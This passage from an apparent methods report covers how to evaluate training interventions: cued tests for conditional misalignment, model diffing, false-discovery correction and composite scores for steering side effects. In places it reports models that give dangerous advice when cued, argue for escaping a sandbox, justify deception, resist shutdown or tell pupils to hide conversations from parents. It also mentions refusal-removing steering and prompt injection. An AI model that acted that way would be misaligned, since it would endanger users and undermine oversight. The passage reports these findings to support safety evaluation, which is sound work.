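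Mai and Kaczér think the model wrongly learns to treat medical situations as a signal to misbehave, because in the training mix they occur only with bad answers. ContextLift copies sentences about such situations from the training prompts and attaches them to some of the good examples. This makes the cued tests more like ContextLift's own training data, so part of the improvement could be limited to prompts that resemble that data. But sentences from everyday chats, unrelated to the three fields, also lowered the cued rates, to 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%, which is better evidence that the model learned something general.

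Evaluators should report at least two results for each remedy, one for prompts with the cue and one for prompts without it, because a single overall rate depends on how often the cue occurs. Misconduct rates similarly depend on how often the model recognizes that it is being tested.

Suppose the homework company has two remedies for its dangerous chemistry data. After remedy P, the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of ordinary conversations and 30% of those that mention chemistry. After remedy Q, the rates are 4% and 8%. These figures are invented.

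| Share of conversations that mention chemistry | Overall rate, remedy P | Overall rate, remedy Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 12% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 6.0% |

Remedy P looks three times as good in a general tutor and much worse in a science tutor, though neither assistant has changed. Using a test set in which half the questions contain the cue means assuming that half of all conversations do. Reporting separate scores with and without the cue lets each customer weight them by how often the cue appears in their own conversations. If people can add the cue on purpose, its usual frequency is a poor guide to the risk, which is one argument for the worst-case rules discussed later.

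The target effect in each cell should come from comparing models under the same prompt. For the homework company, this means testing the original assistant, a version trained on the bad data without a remedy, and a version trained on it with the remedy, each with and without the chemistry cue. Comparing the remedied version with the unremedied one shows how much of the effect the remedy removed, and comparing it with the original shows how much is left to remove. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses a similar layout for inoculated models, with one set of scores without a system prompt and another with the inoculation prompt restored.

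A cue also lengthens the prompt, which can itself change the score. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement about diluting bad data to the test, because longer prompts substantially change the measured misalignment. A third condition with an unrelated cue of similar length can check for this. In Mai and Kaczér's experiment, everyday cues produced 1.1% misaligned answers in security and 1.7% in law after the generic remedy, so in those fields the content of the domain cue caused the misalignment. In medicine, everyday cues produced 11.7%, about twice the rate without any cue, so some of the medical effect is not specific to medicine.

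The judge also needs attention, because an assistant that recommends a dangerous experiment when a pupil mentions chemistry may only be repeating its training. The essay *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that such answers should not count as emergent misalignment, which requires a general change in the model's conduct. Betley replied that the distinction matters most when researchers compare models, since one model may return to its training topic more often. Mai and Kaczér recalculated their rates without prompts that a model could read as a request for advice in the field. The cued rates after the generic remedy fell only slightly, to 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%. The homework company should still count both kinds of dangerous answer as harm, but list them separately because they may need different remedies.

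The test cues should cover the topic of the bad data, its format, and the wording of any inoculation prompt, including harmless prompts that sound similar or mean the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts tend to bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal signals for them are closer to those for the inoculation prompts, so these signals can help evaluators choose cues. As with other held-out tests, someone outside the team should keep some cues back until the remedy is final.

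This assumes the developer knows which training data were bad. The homework company does, but a company that buys data from many suppliers may not, and Dubiński and colleagues think it is unlikely to guess the right cues. Such a company can still build a cued cell for each major source of training data, using that source's usual topics and formats. If the model shows no misalignment in any of these cells, the company can claim that it found no conditional misalignment under the cues it tried, and it should publish the list of cues.

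## Finding and measuring side effects

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces part of the habit to training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors. No evaluation score had dropped and a single mention was harmless, so the habit grew over several models before the company looked for the cause. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 80 times the rate per answer in other modes, though the habit had spread to those too.

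Measuring this side effect is easy once somebody has identified it. An evaluator gives the old and new models the same prompts and counts the word "goblin" in their answers. But a fixed list of benchmarks can't discover the side effect, however long the list is, because nobody would have thought to include a test for that word. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, *model diffing*, in which evaluators look for systematic differences between two models' answers without deciding beforehand what they might be.

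### Comparing two models without a list

Pope and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind for interventions. It works as follows.

1. The researchers sort a large set of prompts into groups on related topics, which they call contexts.
2. The original model and the changed model answer the same prompts.
3. For each context, a strong language model (GPT-5) reads 20 answers from each model and describes in at most 100 words how they differ. This description is the hypothesis.
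4. A cheaper model, the judge, tests the hypothesis on prompts that GPT-5 has not seen. It reads one answer at a time, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
5. A statistical test checks whether the two models' scores differ by more than chance would explain, with a correction for the number of hypotheses.
6. GPT-5 sorts the surviving hypotheses into themes for people to read.

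The blinded test matters because a language model asked how two sets of answers differ will nearly always report a difference, even if the same model wrote both. Suppose GPT-5 proposes that the new homework assistant ends its answers with a quiz question. The judge can use this to tell the assistants apart on fresh prompts if it is true in general, but will do no better than guessing if it was true only of the 20 answers GPT-5 read.

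Pope and colleagues measure the judge's success with the AUC, the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher score than a random answer from the changed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Writing and testing each hypothesis cost about nine cents, so the 200 hypotheses they generated per intervention cost about $18, not counting the computing needed to produce the answers.

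### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing 200 hypotheses at the 5% level without correction could let through about ten false ones. Pope and colleagues therefore control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported, using Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method.

The method starts from p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models did not really differ. The evaluator sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and chooses a rate $q$, usually 5%. The threshold for the $i$-th smallest is

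$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q.$$

The evaluator identifies the last p-value in the list that meets its threshold, and reports the corresponding change and all those above it. Here is an invented example with five suspected changes in the homework assistant.

| Rank | Suspected change | p-value | Threshold | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends answers with a quiz question | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
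| 2 | Gives shorter explanations | 0.023 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | Praises pupils less | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | Uses more formal words | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | Mentions sport more often | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

The third p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the company reports the first three changes. "Shorter explanations" counts even though its p-value of 0.023 is above its own threshold, because the error estimate covers all three changes together. If the assistant had not changed at all, 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 of the five p-values would fall below 0.03 on average. Three did, so the estimated share of false findings among them is 0.15/3, or 5%.

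Without correction, the company would report four changes. Under the stricter Bonferroni rule, which divides 5% by the number of tests, it would report only the change on the quiz questions. Bonferroni guards against even a single false alarm, which is sensible when each finding triggers an expensive response. A few false alarms are acceptable in a search because the evaluator will retest the important findings.

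The 5% is an average over many searches, so a list of 40 findings may contain about two false ones, and the method doesn't identify which. It also works only if the evaluator counts every test. If the company had tried 30 hypotheses and put only the five with the lowest p-values in the table, $M$ should be 30, and none of the five would still count as a finding.

### Planted changes and three real interventions

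Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline could find a known change by telling a Gemini model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist or a believer in Taoism. They ran the test four times for each of 36 personas, leaving out the prompts written for that persona. In every run, at least one of the 35 remaining contexts produced a validated hypothesis that described the persona. Requiring only one match in 35 is a lenient test, so the average is more informative, and 65% of contexts produced a match on average. The rate ranged from 88% for a wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, with the low rate probably due to the model's reluctance to play that part. The changes were fairly blatant, since the model had been told to speak in character.

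The group then examined three real interventions on small Llama models. Reasoning distillation trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, here DeepSeek-R1. For knowledge editing, the group rewrote ten facts stored in the network. Unlearning tries to make a model forget a subject, here Harry Potter. The prompts came from Persona, a set of statements the model can agree or disagree with; BOLD, unfinished sentences from Wikipedia; and TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

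| Intervention | Persona (135 tested) | BOLD (50 tested) | TruthfulQA (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Distillation changed far more than the model's reasoning. The distilled model kept to the topic, described itself as an AI without personal goals, favoured human oversight and rejected harm more consistently. These side effects are good, and Pope and colleagues suspect they come from DeepSeek-R1's own training on human feedback.

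Knowledge editing provides the best evidence that a fixed benchmark can miss side effects. The usual Persona score, which is the probability that the model answers "Yes" to a statement, moved by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, but the model's longer answers changed. After one edit taught the model that a man lived in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died, it began bringing up Albania, Belarus and the USSR. It often described entertainers as political figures. It also answered questions about personality with diagnostic labels and rating scales, and was somewhat more willing to justify deception. On statements about escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment), the Yes score moved by one point, but the edited model more often called the sandbox a prison and argued for escape. This difference in its longer answers was weak, with an AUC of 0.58.

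The Persona prompts revealed no side effects of unlearning. On BOLD, the unlearned model left more sentences unfinished and got more facts wrong, though the differences were mild. An evaluator who used only Persona would have missed them. Pope and colleagues' test of unlearning was their most sensitive, with 400 judgements per hypothesis compared with 120 for distillation, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain why they found so few side effects.

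The number of validated hypotheses is a poor side-effect score. When the group replaced the judge with either of two other models, the average count for knowledge editing fell from 29 per prompt source to 14 or 17. Many hypotheses also overlap, and each tends to combine several differences, so a hypothesis can pass the blinded test even if one of its clauses is wrong. The pipeline produces a list of things that still need to be measured.

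### What a search can miss

Kempf and colleagues compared two diffing methods on models with known changes. One uses a language model to describe the differences, much as Pope and colleagues do. The other compares the features that a second network detects in the answers. One test used a version of Gemma-2-9B from an earlier study, trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, which almost never surfaced in answers to the 1,000 everyday prompts. Both methods did find a real side effect of the training, which was that the model wrote shorter answers, and the language-model method also found that it made more factual errors. These methods can find only behavior that their prompts bring out, which is also why tests can miss conditional misalignment.

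A single measure of how well a hypothesis separates two models, such as AUC, can also hide rare behaviour. Another model was trained on risky financial advice, and the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of held-out prompts but identified the right model whenever it applied. If a behaviour appears in 3.4% of one model's answers and never in the other's, and the remaining answers look alike, the AUC is only about 0.52. Kempf and colleagues therefore report how often a difference appears separately from how reliably it identifies the model. This is better for safety, since a rare difference may be the most harmful one.

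Once a search has suggested a difference, a much simpler test can often measure it. Both methods suggested that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. Kempf and colleagues counted the tables and found them in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

### The cross-effect matrix

Evaluators can also measure a very long list of named behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, and measured how steering each one affected the others in three small models. In steering, a developer adds a direction to the network's internal signals to strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

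For each steered behaviour they used five steering strengths and 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each strength. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Let $s_{jp}$ be the score for behaviour $j$ on prompt $p$ when the steering strength is $\alpha$. The effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is the slope of the best-fitting line through the scores for each prompt, averaged over the $P$ prompts:

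$$b_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\, s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} b_{ijp}.$$

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a prompt's average scores for thoroughness are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.6. The slope is 1.5/10 = 0.15 points per unit of strength, or 0.6 points over the whole range. Because the slope uses all five strengths, one odd result affects it less than it would affect a before-and-after comparison. The values $C_{ij}$ form the *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

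To separate real effects from noise, Ong and colleagues checked whether the slopes agreed across prompts. They divided each average slope by its standard error, $\hat{\sigma}_{ij}/\sqrt{P}$, where $\hat{\sigma}_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the slopes across the $P$ prompts, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the more than 3,000 entries for each model. They also rebuilt the matrix from each half of the prompts, and the two versions agreed well, with rank correlations from 0.73 to 0.86. In a small control with random steering directions, scores moved by only about 0.007 points.

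Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Entries that failed the test became zero in the matrix, but the design could typically detect only effects above about 0.1 points, so a zero doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model ranked answers very similarly, but a researcher who rated answers met the team's preset standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

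The side effects were correlated. A single pattern, whether answers were longer and more explanatory or terser, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Thirty significant side effects may therefore mostly reflect one change, which matters when an evaluator pools them.

Side effects between two behaviours could also be asymmetric. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. Developers sometimes judge the risk of a steering direction by its similarity to the directions for other behaviours. Similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict these differences, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in the matrix of side effects.

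### Forecasting side effects

Measuring a full matrix takes about 128,000 answers per model, so Ong and colleagues tried to forecast it using between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers. They fitted a linear map that predicts how a change at one layer of the network affects a later layer, and a detector for each behaviour at that later layer. The forecast is the detector's response to the steering direction after the map has been applied to it.

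The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the effects in the tenth it forecast to be largest, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58% of cases. The simple similarity check was right in 66% to 75% of cases in its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods could be chance. Unlike the similarity check, the new method also covers behaviours nobody has managed to steer.

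It was worse at picking out the largest effects. The tenth of behaviours it ranked highest contained about a fifth of them, and the top half contained 62% to 69%, compared with 50% for a random half. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change under steering worked better, but this requires earlier measurements. Forecasts like these can help an evaluator decide what to test first, but they don't justify leaving a behaviour untested.

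Forecasting from training data may be even harder. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, searched for harmless-looking data with effects a reader would not expect. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting like someone from the nineteenth century. One of their four search methods generated descriptions of datasets, trained a small model on the resulting data, and kept and modified the descriptions that worked best. Each dataset had about 150 questions and answers. One contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

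Stronger judges that the search had not used then rescored the 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 still raised the target behaviour above its usual rate. Of these, 72% also did so in all five other models the group trained. The collection shows that such data are easy to produce on purpose, but not how often they turn up by accident, because one of the four methods alone went through about 190,000 datasets.

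Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 of the datasets, choosing from the eight behaviours.

| Share of correct predictions | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset induces | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour the search had aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Frontier models are clearly better at this than people, but the 86% overstates their skill. Two thirds of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67%, ahead of the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. Choosing from eight options is also much easier than the task a developer faces. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to name up to four side effects without a list of options, across the whole collection, one of its guesses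 fully matched the intended behaviour for only 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. A developer could reasonably have a model read the training data and add every predicted effect to the list of side effects to measure, but should still run an open search after training.

### How discovered effects enter the record

A side effect found by searching is exploratory, like any other unplanned finding, until the evaluator confirms it on fresh prompts. The blinded test in Pope and colleagues' pipeline uses held-out prompts, but it is not enough to confirm a finding, because those prompts come from the same source as the ones that suggested the hypothesis, the same judge scores all of them, and the hypothesis may bundle several claims. To confirm the finding, the evaluator turns it into one named measure, decides in advance how much change would matter, and scores both models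 on new prompts from other sources. The homework company would define its measure as "the share of answers that end with a quiz question" and count those answers. It should report the effect size from this second test, because a search is more likely to pick out differences that happened to look large the first time.

Testing on new prompts is enough to support a claim about one trained model. Researchers also need to train and test new copies of the model if they want to claim that the training data or method causes the effect. When Ye and colleagues repeated the training on datasets they had linked to side effects, some of the datasets did not produce the effect again.

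If the test confirms a harmful effect beyond the limit, the company should withdraw any earlier verdict of success and say why. If it doesn't, the company should keep the finding in the record with both results. In either case, it should add the new measure to the list for the next version of the assistant, since the same training may bring the effect back.

A company should act on a severe finding before a retest confirms it. Suppose that in 3 of 2,000 answers the new assistant tells a pupil to hide a conversation from their parents, and the old assistant never does. Three cases are too few to show that the training is responsible, but the assistant did write those answers, and that is enough reason to hold back the release. The retest must also be large enough to find such rare cases. At that rate, a retest of 200 answers has a 74% chance of containing none, against about 5% for 2,000.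 If the change is minor, such as fewer words of praise, the company can release the assistant and retest later.

Removing a component of training to fix a side effect is itself an intervention, so it needs its own baseline, list of side-effect measures and search for other side effects. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic found that training on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, and left it out of Opus 4.8. Honesty improved, but the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* notes some backsliding in adversarial situations, including prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. It considers the missing training the likely cause.

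## Combining target effect and side effects in one score

The homework company may have one target effect and a dozen side effects, and want a single number for ranking versions of its assistant. Researchers have developed such combined scores furthest for activation steering, which changes a model by an adjustable amount. Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour but also does more damage elsewhere, so researchers need a rule for choosing the strength.

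### Activation steering

While a language model runs, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation. In the simplest form of activation steering, developers add a fixed list of numbers, the direction, to the activations at one layer:

$$v' = v + \alpha d.$$

Here $v$ is the original activation, $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. To find a direction for a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, developers can run the model on texts that mention the bridge and texts that don't, then subtract the average activation for the second set from the average for the first. This method is called DiffMean. Adding the direction makes the model bring up the bridge when someone asks about something else. If the strength is too high, the model may ignore the question or repeat itself.

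*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared DiffMean with other methods on 500 concepts and two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge model gave each steered answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. Relevance fell with every method as steering strength increased. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.58, about as well as people's scores correlated with each other (0.57). Neither correlation is high, so any composite of such scores will also be noisy.

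### Arithmetic and harmonic means

The arithmetic mean, or plain average, of a concept score $c$, a relevance score $r$ and a fluency score $f$ is their sum divided by three. Wu and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead:

$$A = \frac{c + r + f}{3}, \qquad H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}.$$

If any of the three scores is zero, $H$ is zero.

| Steered answer | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
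|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses the concept but drifts from the question | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Is weak on both concept and relevance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Expresses the concept and ignores the question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Answers well without a trace of the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

With the arithmetic mean, a top score for the concept can make up for an answer that ignores the question. The harmonic mean prevents this, but it gives zero both to an answer that ignores the question and to a good answer that the steering did not affect. That is reasonable for comparing steering methods, where a method with no effect has failed, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of two interventions is safe to release.

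The harmonic mean $H$ also weights the scores implicitly. A small improvement in one score raises $H$ in proportion to one over the square of that score. If concept and fluency each score 2 and relevance scores 1, a small improvement in relevance therefore raises $H$ four times as much as the same improvement in concept or fluency.

The score also depends on whether $H$ is computed before or after averaging over answers. AxBench computes $H$ for each answer and then averages. If one answer scores 2, 0 and 2 on the three components and another scores 0, 2 and 2, each has an $H$ of zero, so the average is zero. Averaging the components first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a harmonic mean of 1.2, although neither answer was what the developer wanted.

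On AxBench's combined score, which runs from 0 to 2, prompting the model to include the concept averaged 0.89. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.54, and DiffMean averaged 0.24. The combined score alone doesn't show whether DiffMean's answers lacked the concept or the steering damaged them.

The harmonic mean has an older use in knowledge editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME and scored it on three percentages. The first is how often the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new fact than to the old one in the original wording, and the second is the same for paraphrases. The third is how often the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct fact than to the new one for related subjects. For example, if an edit turns the physicist Pierre Curie into a medical researcher, the model should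 still identify other physicists as physicists. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also used it for edits of many facts at once.

The table shows some of the results for ordinary fine-tuning, which ROME outperformed. "Constrained" fine-tuning limits how much the network's weights may change. The arithmetic means are not in the paper.

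| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases | Related subjects | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 39.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 69.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 76.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 66.9 |

Fine-tuned GPT-J accepted the new facts but got nearly 90% of the related ones wrong. Its arithmetic mean rose greatly, while its harmonic mean barely changed. However, the harmonic mean doesn't distinguish side effects from failures to generalize. In the two GPT-2 XL rows, fine-tuning damaged related facts, a side effect, while constrained fine-tuning often failed to carry over to new wordings, yet their harmonic means are within two points of each other.

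A composite score also misses any effect that its components don't measure. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, and found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent. The composite does not include fluency, and the separate automatic fluency measure did not show the loss.

### Subtracting and dividing

Another option is the *net steering effect* from *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), which is the target effect minus the side effects, or spillover. A judge model compares the steered and unsteered answers to the same question and picks the one that emphasizes a given value more. The target effect is the share of comparisons that the steered answer wins on the intended value, and the spillover is the share it wins on other values. For both, 50% means no change.

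Suppose answers steered towards honesty win 80% of comparisons on honesty and 60% on other values. Subtracting the second share from the first gives a net effect of 20 points. Shares of 70% and 50% also give 20 points, but with no spillover. Shares of 60% and 30% give 30 points, the highest score of the three, even though steering makes the answers worse on other values.

*SteeringSafety* divides instead. It tests five steering methods on three main models and 18 datasets, covering areas such as refusal, bias, hallucination and sycophancy. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score after it, the two parts of the ratio are

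$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{target}} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{other}} (y'_d - y_d)^2}.$$

The sums run over the $n$ datasets for the target behaviour and the $m$ datasets for everything else. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of a side effect, in raw points.

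These different scales can make a ratio misleading. Suppose steering raises accuracy on a bias test from 90% to 91.5%, and two other tests move by 2 points each. The method has closed 15% of the remaining gap, so the ratio is 15/2 = 7.5, even though the 1.5-point gain is smaller than either side effect. *SteeringSafety* leaves side effects unscaled for a good reason, since scaling could make a one-point change on a test with a 99% baseline look as large as a hundred-point change elsewhere. But the resulting difference in scales is a reason to report the two numbers separately.

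The published ratios show that a method can score high with a small target effect. LAT, which derives its direction from differences between randomly paired activations, scored 7.05 for bias on Gemma-2-2B and 8.37 on Qwen-2.5-7B, though no method closed even 20% of the gap on bias. On refusal, where steering is an attack that stops the model from refusing harmful requests, DIM closed more than half of the gap on Qwen but scored only 4.62. On Qwen, the ratios imply a typical side effect below about 2.4 points for LAT and above about 10.8 for DIM. LAT did little damage, but its effect on bias was too small for anyone who needed a large change.

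Ratios become even harder to interpret when steering makes the target behaviour worse. An effectiveness of −10% with side effects of 2 points gives −5, while the same effectiveness with side effects of 20 points gives −0.5, so sorting methods by this ratio ranks the more damaging one higher. Negative ratios do occur in practice. DIM's ratio for bias was −2.75 on the smallest Qwen model, 0.54 on the middle one and 6.88 on the largest.

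Another weakness of entanglement is that it squares the changes, so an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size. The benchmark's appendix therefore splits the squared total into harmful and beneficial parts. Across all the experiments, 84.3% of the total was harmful, so treating entanglement as damage is usually a fair approximation. The exception was the effect of refusal steering on tests of honesty and factual accuracy. Entanglement there was 6.6 points, made up of 3.6 points of harm and 5.5 of benefit ($3.6^2 + 5.5^2 \approx 6.6^2$), so only 30% of the squared change was harmful. Averaging the gains and losses instead would hide some side effects, since a 10-point gain and a 10-point loss would cancel out.

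### SteerScope's pooled side effects

AxBench counts only lost relevance and lost fluency as damage. SteerScope, an evaluation suite that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, has eleven metrics for side effects. Another of its 15 metrics measures how strongly the model expresses the target concept. The team tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison.

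| Group | Side-effect measures |
|---|---|
| Language quality | Fluency |
| Abilities | Relevance, following precise instructions, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics |
| Safety and reliability | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, two measures of social bias, truthfulness |

The remaining three describe how far a method's effect carries over to other languages, how much training data the method needs, and how much its effect depends on the choice of examples.

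To pool the side effects, Yang and colleagues express each one as a loss $\ell_j$, the amount by which steering worsened the measure divided by the length of the measure's scale. They then take the plain average:

$$S = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \ell_j.$$

If fluency drops from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, the loss is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If nothing else changes, $S$ is 0.2/11, or about 0.02. An $S$ of 0.11 could mean that all 11 measures got worse by 11% of their scales, or that two got worse by 60% and the other nine stayed the same.

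For methods with adjustable strength, pooled side effects generally grew with the target effect. A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and varies its strength from token to token, had an especially strong target effect. On a two-point scale, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with pooled side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It beats prompting on AxBench's composite score, but with the longer list of side effects, it no longer beats prompting on both target effect and side effects. No activation steering method produced stronger concept expression than prompting without also causing larger pooled side effects.

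Despite this result, a developer who needs a stronger effect may have to use steering and accept its side effects, because the prompt in this comparison has no strength setting. The study also covers only two small models, steered mostly at a single layer to mention arbitrary concepts, so it is weaker evidence about steering for honesty or safety.

A-PSR's lead on the AxBench composite also depends on the amount of training data. With 144 examples per concept, A-PSR gained more than prompting on 50 text concepts (0.95 compared with 0.84 on the smaller model). In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, A-PSR gained 0.63 and prompting gained 0.79. The tests differed in other ways too, but the order also reversed on the larger model.

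### Other weightings

If the eleven measures are weighted equally, abilities and safety each get 5/11 of the total weight and fluency gets 1/11. The cross-effect matrix showed that side effects are often correlated, so equal weights can also count one underlying change several times.

Differences in scale also weight the tests unequally. The truthfulness test offers two options per question, so a model that can no longer tell them apart still answers about half the questions correctly, while fluency can fall to zero. Dividing both losses by the full scale therefore gives truthfulness less influence on the total. Scores that are already low for the original model also have little room to fall, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this hid some of the damage to the smaller model.

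They checked whether their main finding depends on equal weights by drawing a million random sets of weights. For each set, they recalculated the pooled side effects and looked for any method, at any strength, that both expressed the concept more strongly and did less total damage than prompting. The table gives the share of draws in which they found no such method.

| How they drew the weights | Gemma-2-2B-it | Gemma-2-9B-it |
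|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Most of the weight on a few measures | 88.6% | 92.1% |

This is a strong check, and other evaluators could easily copy it because it needs no new tests. It shows that the comparison with prompting hardly depends on the weights unless someone cares about very few of the measures, as people often do. A company that runs a medical helpline, for example, may care mainly about refusals of harmless requests. Such a company should look at that measure directly, because on the larger model it ranked the methods in an order that had little in common with the rankings by most other measures, or partly reversed them.

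### Retention across languages

Yang and colleagues chose one steering strength per method on English prompts and kept it for the four held-out languages. To calculate retention, they divided the average gain in the AxBench composite in those languages by the gain in English, measuring each gain against the unsteered model in the same language.

HyperSteer and FLAS produced two of the weakest results on the smaller model. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a direction for each concept, while FLAS uses a second network to move the activations in several steps.

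| Change from the unsteered model | HyperSteer, English | HyperSteer, other languages | FLAS, English | FLAS, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept expression | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Gain in the composite | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

HyperSteer's retention is 0.57 (0.34/0.58) and FLAS's is 0.43 (0.26/0.62), both calculated from unrounded scores. From these two retention figures alone, a reader might conclude that both methods work poorly outside English and that FLAS is somewhat worse.

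The component scores show that the two methods failed in different ways. HyperSteer kept its whole target gain in the other languages, but did about twice as much damage to relevance and nearly three times as much to fluency. FLAS lost more than half of its target gain, and its damage to relevance shrank a little, perhaps because the steering had less effect overall. A developer might try HyperSteer at a lower strength outside English. For FLAS, a lower strength would probably weaken the target effect further, so training on more languages seems a better first attempt.

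Retention calculated from concept expression alone is 1.01 for HyperSteer and 0.44 for FLAS, which makes the difference between them obvious. Evaluators should therefore calculate retention from the target effect and list the side effects in each domain next to it. HyperSteer's kind of failure was more common than FLAS's. Among the 13 methods with a large enough gain in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency.

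A method can also fail differently on different models. On the larger model, FLAS kept 88% of its gain in concept expression, but its loss of relevance grew from 0.41 to 0.71, much as HyperSteer's did. Its main problem had changed, although the rise in retention from 0.43 to 0.70 makes this look like a milder case of the same problem.

Like any ratio, retention can mislead when its denominator is small. On the larger model, the method with the highest retention, Linear Probe (1.23), had a composite gain of only 0.21 in English and 0.26 elsewhere. A-PSR's retention was lower, at 0.96, but it is the better choice because it gained 1.18 in English and 1.13 elsewhere.

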